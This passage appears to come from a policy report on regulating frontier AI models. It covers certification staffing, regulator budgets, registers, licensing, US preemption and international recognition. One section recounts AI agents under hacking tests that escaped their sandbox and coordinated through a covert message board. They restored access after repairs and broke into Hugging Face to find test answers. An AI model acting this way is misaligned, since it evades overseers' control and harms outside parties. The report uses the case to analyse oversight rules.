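Certification takes less staff time if officials examine only some models in depth. If they cleared 30 of the 40 after a 10-day check and spent 300 days on each of the other 10, the total would fall to 3,300 staff-days, or 15 people. The saving depends on the short check detecting dangerous models, and a developer would have a strong incentive to make a model look ordinary during those 10 days.

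Queues can also form even when the agency has enough staff on average. Fifty-five people supply about 1,000 staff-days a month, so if developers submitted eight models in the same month, the examinations would take about ten weeks even if everybody worked on them full time. A shortage of one kind of expert would be worse. If each examination needs 20 days from a virologist and the agency has only three, it can finish only 33 models a year, however many other people it hires.

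### The staff and money that regulators have

The EU has the broadest legal powers over general-purpose models, but the team that uses them is small. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that, before the powers took effect, the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds. In late July 2026, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* put the unit at 36 people. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

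At 300 days a model, 36 people could certify 26 models a year if they did nothing else. The EU does not ask them to certify any, and they already have plenty of other work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls the office significantly under-resourced. It notes that the Omnibus gave the office further duties, such as supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The complaints continued after enforcement began. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work.

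The office can reduce its workload by choosing which providers to focus on. According to Christoph, the Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that signed its code of practice and send more requests to those that did not. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI says regulators should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Her advice fits the staffing example, in which visiting 8 developers takes far less work than examining 40 models.

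Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British government also freed the institute from many civil service constraints, and at least two people had moved there from the EU office when the article appeared in 2025. But the institute is not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with developers and cannot order them to delay a release, so its record is better evidence that a government can hire testers than that it can enforce a law.

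In the United States, Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Broadband Breakfast reported that the June 2026 draft of the federal bill that became the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, or ten times the 2024 amount per year. Congress has not passed the bill. In September 2026, New York's DIGIT had only just hired its first full-time employee for the RAISE Act. A few people could run New York's list of developers but could not examine the developers' models.

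The FDA, the American drug regulator, employed more than 5,000 people in its drug centre before the job cuts of 2025. The centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024, so it had about 100 employees for each new drug, compared with fewer than 2 for each model in the invented example. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the centre also handles generic drugs, inspects factories and monitors the safety of medicines already on sale. Still, 300 days may be a low estimate for an examination as thorough as the FDA's.

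Certification may be harder to staff than to fund. If the 55 officials each cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $13.75 million, or about $344,000 for each of the 40 models. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. Frontier developers could afford similar fees, which would also help pay for the computing that tests require. It is harder to find 55 people who can do the work and would rather work for a government than for a developer.

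### What the rules cost developers

The best-known official estimates of compliance cost come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for high-risk systems would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system priced at €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5 to 9 percent of the price. A company without a quality management system would pay much more, because setting one up could cost €193,000 to €330,000.

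A recruitment firm that sells one tool would feel the second cost far more than a large software company would. Guha and colleagues found a similar pattern in the US government. When a presidential order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, smaller agencies struggled more than large ones. American securities law addresses this disparity by requiring less of smaller companies.

These estimates are of little use for frontier models, for which the fixed cost of paperwork is small compared with the cost of training. Delay is likely to cost more than the paperwork. Suppose Aldermoor expects Heron to earn $300 million in its first year. Each month it waits for a certificate then postpones $25 million of revenue, and Aldermoor may lose some of that revenue permanently if a rival reaches customers first. If the agency has too few virologists to review Heron promptly, the delay could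 cost Aldermoor more than all the required tests. A register does not cause this delay, and a technical requirement does so only if the developer has not built the feature in time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a useful test for the three tools because it happened during development and the company has described it in detail.

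According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally and did not intend to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale. The behaviour began while the research model was in training. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May, one had also reached the internet without permission.

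An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had restored both the message board and their internet access, and on 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for answers to their test, in which OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some agents refused to join in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

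Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from OpenAI. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. A regulator with a right of access could have chosen which dates to examine.

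### What each rule would have changed

Registration before release would have revealed nothing about the main model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol might have had an entry, but McKernon and colleagues propose no field for what agents do on the company's internal network. The emergency contact might have helped Hugging Face or the police reach the right person sooner once somebody suspected OpenAI.

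New York's quarterly summaries of internal risk come closer. If the duty to provide them had already applied, the summary for April to June would have been due on 30 July, more than two weeks after the break-in. It would also have covered the agents' behaviour only if OpenAI had assessed it as a possible catastrophic risk.

A certificate for release would not have prevented the incident either, for the same reason. The broader scheme in *Certified Safe*, which requires approval before internal use, would have applied only if it counted a hacking test as "use". Certification could also make such incidents more likely. OpenAI was running the tests to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need, and it had deliberately left out protections that customers' versions have. A certifier would demand the same kind of test from every applicant, with safeguards reduced, and officials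 might repeat some of them. A government that requires dangerous-capability tests should first make sure that developers and officials can contain them.

A licensing requirement for training could have let officials examine OpenAI's precautions before the training runs began in May, if the model was large enough to need a licence. Officials would probably have approved the precautions, because OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and believed it was sound. The agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

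The conditions attached to a licence might have done more good than the initial review. If OpenAI had been required to tell officials within 72 hours whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, officials could have known by the end of May, about six weeks before the break-in, and ordered a pause. But the report would have had to come from a company where the people who saw the warning and the people who could act on it lacked a shared understanding. A reporting duty works only if staff know what to report and to whom, which inspectors can check by asking them.

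A containment requirement deals most directly with what went wrong, but its effect would have depended heavily on its wording. OpenAI had not given these agents internet access, so it could have believed it was complying with a rule that only forbade such access. But the agents could use an internal service for installing software, which had its own connection to the internet. A stricter rule would have barred agents that practise hacking from any service with an outside connection. Inspectors could have found this problem on a plan of the network, without discovering the unknown flaws. The stricter rule would have made the tests slower and more awkward to run, but that seems reasonable when the test is meant to bring out a model's ability to attack computers.

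The law could also require developers to monitor agents during tests. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company made it afterwards, knowing what to look for. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A legislature could adopt a similar rule, and an inspector could test compliance by triggering an alert without warning.

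The incident therefore supports the claim that rules triggered by release miss harm during development. It was not an isolated case, as AP reported in the same month that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Release is still a sensible trigger for rules against other dangers, such as a customer asking Heron for help with a nerve agent. An earlier trigger is not enough by itself. New York's registration duty begins during development, but officials would have learned nothing about the AI agents from the company's name and owners.

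Inspecting developers takes few staff in the staffing example, but two visits a year would probably have missed the warning signs. About 46 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the break-in, so inspectors who came every six months, on dates unrelated to these events, would have had roughly a one in four chance of arriving during that period. Officials stationed permanently at developers' offices, which Schuett and colleagues mention as one form of close supervision, would have had a better chance of noticing the signs. Stationing two at each of 8 developers would require 16 people, fewer than a third of the certifying staff. They would need the right to read test logs, the skill to understand them, and someone in government they could call who had the power to stop a test.

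## Recommendations on order, institutions and international agreement

Officials who discover a dangerous test in progress need somebody in government with the legal power to stop it. Legislators must therefore choose an institution as well as a policy tool. They also need to decide what to introduce first, and how far one state or country should rely on another's checks.

### A register first, or stronger duties at once

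McKernon and colleagues would start with a register, which could help officials find the models that later rules cover. If the register were badly designed, the main harm would be extra paperwork.

Starting small also has a political advantage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) describes three bills, in California, New York and Michigan, that focused on transparency partly in response to the dispute over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would still have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but the law that takes effect in January 2027 relies on disclosure instead.

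Guha and colleagues would begin with reports of accidents and other harm, because officials know least about risks that are only now emerging. Officials can learn from these reports what has gone wrong, and from a register which models exist. The two work better together, because a register gives the models in the reports consistent names.

Critics of the gradual approach fear that legislators will pass a weak law and then lose interest. In September 2023 Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told a Senate subcommittee that transparency was a necessary half measure and that lawmakers should not stop there. The AI Now Institute argued the same year that a focus on audits could distract from stronger rules. The precedents that McKernon and colleagues cite give this worry some support, because many of those registers are run by regulators with strong powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory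 Commission, for example, keeps a registry of products containing nuclear material and also inspects their manufacturers.

China is the clearest example of a quick move from registration to stronger rules. It began with algorithm filings in 2022 and added approval before launch for many generative AI services in 2023. A register therefore need not delay stronger rules, though Chinese regulators did not have to win a vote in a divided legislature. In the United States, the 2023 reporting requirement had not led to stronger rules by the time President Trump revoked it.

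A legislature could reduce the risk that regulation stops at a register by putting the later stages in the same statute. Registration and incident reporting might start in the first year, and minimum security requirements for model weights in the second. Examination before release could follow once officials had shown that their tests worked. Each stage would then begin without another vote, although a later legislature could still repeal it.

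### Duties that tighten with capability

The later stages could also depend on what models can do. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capabilities and relax if progress slows. They wanted governments to require registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and to prepare to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable models.

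A statute might require stronger security once a model can give an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon. If the duty applied only to models that had failed a test for this ability, developers would have a reason not to test their models, or to test them badly. The statute could avoid this by having officials run the test and by applying the duty to every developer above a compute threshold as soon as any one model failed. Some developers would then pay for security that their own models did not need.

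The regulator also has to be ready before the capability appears. If officials begin hiring biologists only after a model fails the test, nobody will be able to enforce the duty when it takes effect. Publishing the test and the resulting duties in advance would help developers prepare too, though it would make the test easier to game.

The US House text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, requires the under secretary of commerce for AI security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but only allows them to be raised. That makes sense if large models become ordinary, but if distillation made small models dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

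### What surveys of experts found

Surveys show that experts widely support safety practices, but the surveys give little guidance on which rule should come first, and the best-known results are old.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 68 percent wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, and 59 percent thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and about 70 percent wanted safety research to have more priority.

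In April and May 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues ran a survey closer to the subject of certification. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. For each of five practices, 98 percent agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) should adopt it. The practices were risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, restrictions on how customers use them, and red-teaming.

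In late 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues published a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose models. Three of these had the agreement of more than 60 percent of the experts in each of four risk areas: incident reports and sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release.

These results are good evidence that many specialists in 2023 and 2024 valued examination before release. They are much weaker evidence of support for licensing, because an expert can want companies to hire auditors without wanting the government to forbid release until an audit is finished. Respondents to the two smaller surveys were selected for their expertise, so those percentages do not describe AI researchers as a whole. All four surveys predate the agents' attack on Hugging Face and the passage of the New York, California and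 Illinois laws, and opinions may have changed since.

### Which institution should be in charge

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, with existing agencies doing much of the work. The bills now before Congress are similarly divided. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a new department, while others would give the job to the departments of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

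A new agency could hire for the task from the start and would have no older mission to distract it. But it would take time to set up and might duplicate the work of agencies that already understand medicine or banking. Guha and colleagues advise against a new "super-agency" for AI. Their advice is most persuasive for uses of AI in fields that already have a regulator, and less so for frontier models, whose most severe dangers cross those fields.

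An existing department can start sooner but may have conflicting aims. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided those jobs in 1974. The Commerce Department, which would enforce the FRONTIER Act, exists partly to help American business, so its officials might hesitate to suspend an important exporter's leading product.

A third approach separates technical investigation from enforcement. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but only regulators such as the FAA can order them. For AI, a testing institute could be paired with an agency that has legal powers. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already fills much of the technical role, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily. They might share less if its results could lead to a penalty, so the law would have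 to make access compulsory. Congress has also not formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so a later administration could close it more easily.

Congress would also have to decide who can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require Commerce officials to persuade a federal judge in Washington before a suspension took effect, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Going to court first protects developers better against a mistaken or political order, but an agent attacking other companies' computers can do a lot of damage while a judge reads the evidence.

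Bills that assign the power to different departments may also conflict, even if each assignment is sensible. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could provide a different way only if it expressly mentioned that section. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security its own shutdown power. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, Aldermoor could argue that a Homeland Security order was invalid, and a court would have to settle the question during an emergency.

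### Staff, inspections and whistleblowers

Any of these institutions would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Congress lets federal banking regulators set salaries outside the normal civil service scale, and it could do the same for AI examiners. Agencies can also borrow university researchers for up to two years, and can usually extend the arrangement. Borrowed experts help with short investigations, but a regulator that depends on them loses experience each time they leave.

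Officials need powers of inspection as much as they need skill. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary read a verifier's unredacted reports and order an extra assessment after a serious incident or to check earlier findings. But officials would still rely on a private verifier to examine the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, insists that private examiners cannot replace the government's own authority. A simple amendment would let officials accompany a verifier on any visit, which would also help them judge the verifier's competence.

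Employees may notice a problem months before an inspector does. But the FRONTIER Act gives them no channel for reporting violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The June draft that preceded the bill protected AI employees who reported wrongdoing, according to Broadband Breakfast. Anthropic's proposal would also protect them.

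Congress could also pay whistleblowers for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected in successful cases worth more than $1 million. The same percentages would be a weaker incentive under New York's law, where the highest award for a first violation would be $300,000, or 30 percent of the $1 million maximum penalty. That may be less than a year's pay for a researcher who risks never working in the industry again. Such researchers would probably benefit more from protection against dismissal and a confidential channel to someone who understands the evidence.

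### Review dates

Several proposals set dates for officials to reconsider the rules. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks every year. An official can still review an outdated rule and leave it unchanged. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the under secretary to publish the reasons for each decision on thresholds.

An expiry date is a stronger way to force a decision. Under the June draft, the disclosure and auditing duties and the freeze on state laws would all have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress did nothing, states could have started regulating again. The July bill's override of state law has no expiry date, so a future Congress could neglect the federal rules while states remained unable to write better ones.

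### Federal and state authority in the United States

*Preemption* is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal *ceiling* stops states from adding stricter duties, while a federal *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 was narrower, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. An explanatory document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed the California laws the draft would override, including part of SB 942, the labelling law, and a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

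Few people outside the industry liked the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, which researches law and AI, thought Congress should reject the draft as written, but called a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers an excellent first step. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned on 16 June that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

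The July bill covers disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

The meaning of "new" is unclear. King describes the bill as overriding new state laws, which suggests that older ones would survive. But the word "enforce" could also cover existing laws, if "new" means any duty that federal law does not contain. Whether New York's register survives could depend on which reading is correct, because the bill covers requirements to register before developing or releasing a model.

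The bill offers states a partial substitute for their own rules. A state attorney general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and could sue developers who broke the federal duties. This would supplement a small federal office with state investigators and lawyers, but it would not let states impose new duties in response to new dangers.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a revised summary that turns the override into a floor, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, also with a floor, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject a federal ceiling.

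Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal, so each is best identified by its sponsors. The dispute over section 9 shows that a bill's effect on state law depends on its exact wording, so the effect of the representatives' proposal will remain open until they draft the text.

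If a federal law sets a floor and allows "more protective" state laws, its drafters have to decide how to compare the two. Suppose federal law requires an incident report within 72 hours, and a state requires one within 24 hours but for fewer kinds of incident. If courts compare whole statutes, a developer might escape a useful state deadline because the rest of the state law is weak. Comparing one duty at a time avoids this but leaves developers with a mixture of state and federal rules.

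Industry groups argue that such mixtures are expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence of what a few frontier laws would cost.

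OpenAI has suggested a compromise it calls "reverse federalism". Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. New York, California and Illinois could accept this fairly easily, since their laws already overlap. It would still matter whether states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let Congress override state laws only if the federal framework were strong, and only for the particular tasks Congress had taken on. It also opposes giving developers immunity from lawsuits in return for compliance. The July bill does not give developers that immunity, but it would shield licensed verifiers from nearly all claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed.

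### One developer with several regulators

Suppose that it is 2028, that Congress has passed the duties in the July bill as a floor, and that the state laws remain in force. Aldermoor has revenue of $600 million, has spent $2 billion on AI in three years, and sells access to Heron in the United States and Europe. It would have to:

- file its identity, offices and owners with New York every two years and with the Commerce Department every year
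- send summaries of the risks from internal use to New York, California and the Commerce Department, normally every three months
- hire an auditor to check its compliance with Illinois law and with its own framework under federal law
- notify the European Commission of each model that passes the EU's compute threshold.

The summaries alone would come to 12 submissions a year, but Aldermoor could probably write four and send each to three offices. One auditor could also do both audits in a single visit. The work would therefore grow more slowly than the number of regulators, as long as they ask for the same things.

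Different definitions of a reportable incident cause more trouble. If thieves copy Heron's weights, the federal bill requires a report within 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice gives signatories five days. New York and California require a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Aldermoor's lawyers would have to work through each definition while its engineers were still working out what the thieves had taken.

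Regulators can remove much of this burden without agreeing on every rule. American mortgage companies already apply for licences in many states through one online system. With a similar system for AI, a developer could report the facts of an incident once, and the system would send the report to each office whose definition the incident met. States would keep their own rules, and Aldermoor would be less likely to miss a deadline.

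### Shared entries and recognised certificates

McKernon and colleagues recommend national registers that follow international standards, so that governments can compare entries. Countries would need to count training compute in the same way and give each model the same name, but they could set different thresholds. The smallest version of Heron, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, could therefore appear in a European register and not an American one.

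Shipping has a useful precedent. Since 1996 most large merchant ships on international voyages have had to carry an identification number that stays with the ship when its name, owner or flag changes. A permanent number for each released model could help officials in several countries recognise Heron inside other companies' products. It would work less well for downloaded copies, whose users can remove the number. Governments would probably share names and numbers readily but be more careful with test results and descriptions of how a developer guards its weights.

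*Mutual recognition* goes further, because one country accepts another's certificate instead of repeating the examination. If five countries each spent 300 staff-days examining Heron, recognition could cut the total from 1,500 staff-days to 300. Aldermoor could also release the model everywhere at once.

Countries take a long time to trust each other's inspectors. The United States and the EU signed an agreement covering inspections of drug factories in 1998, but the FDA did not accept the inspectors of every EU country for human medicines until July 2019. Those inspectors were checking factories against established manufacturing rules, whereas examiners of frontier models do not yet have agreed tests.

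If two countries accept each other's certificates, a dangerous model that one certifies by mistake would also go on sale in the other without a second check. Developers might also apply first in the more lenient country. A cautious agreement could start by recognizing only security inspections, which have clearer criteria, and let each country run its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

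In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed that an international organisation set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify the countries that met them. Each country would regulate its own developers. Member states would refuse imports of goods that contained AI from uncertified countries or had used it in their supply chains. They could also stop selling those countries the specialised chips needed to train large models.

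Suppose the government of Aldermoor's home country passes adequate laws but never hires anyone to enforce them, and the government loses its certificate. Aldermoor can then no longer sell Heron in member states or buy the chips for its next model. This is hard on Aldermoor, which may have broken no rule, but it gives the company a strong reason to want a competent regulator at home. The arrangement also limits how much developers must reveal to foreigners, because the international body inspects governments and does not need every company's secrets.

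Trager and colleagues used civil aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It cannot ground an airline, so other countries impose the penalties. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico did not meet the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023.

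Countries in this system also accept each other's certificates for individual aircraft, provided that the certifying country meets the minimum standards. But other regulators did not rely entirely on the FAA's judgment of the 737 MAX. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European regulators reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again. A recognition agreement for AI would similarly need to let a country suspend recognition quickly and examine a model for itself.

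AI lacks the agreed standards and long accident record that make the aviation system work. An aircraft also has to land, which gives the receiving country an obvious place to stop it. Heron could reach users over the internet, or as a file that someone had already downloaded. Ordinary goods would be even harder for customs officers to check, because nobody can tell by looking at a chair whether an uncertified model helped design it. A trade ban would be more practical for chips and for large online services, which have identifiable sellers. Excluded countries might still challenge such a ban under world trade rules, and its defenders would have to rely on exceptions for safety or national security.

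The international body would also have to detect secret training runs in countries that did not want inspectors. The largest runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide completely, but an inspector who finds a data centre still has to find out what is being trained there.

The threat of exclusion from a coalition works only if its members control something that outsiders need. The June draft in Congress would have had American officials form coalitions on AI standards with like-minded governments, and FedScoop reports that it expressly excluded China. Such a coalition could pressure a small country that wanted advanced chips. It would have much less influence over China, which has its own frontier developers and a growing chip industry. China would also have no reason to change its rules to qualify, because it would be excluded whatever it did.
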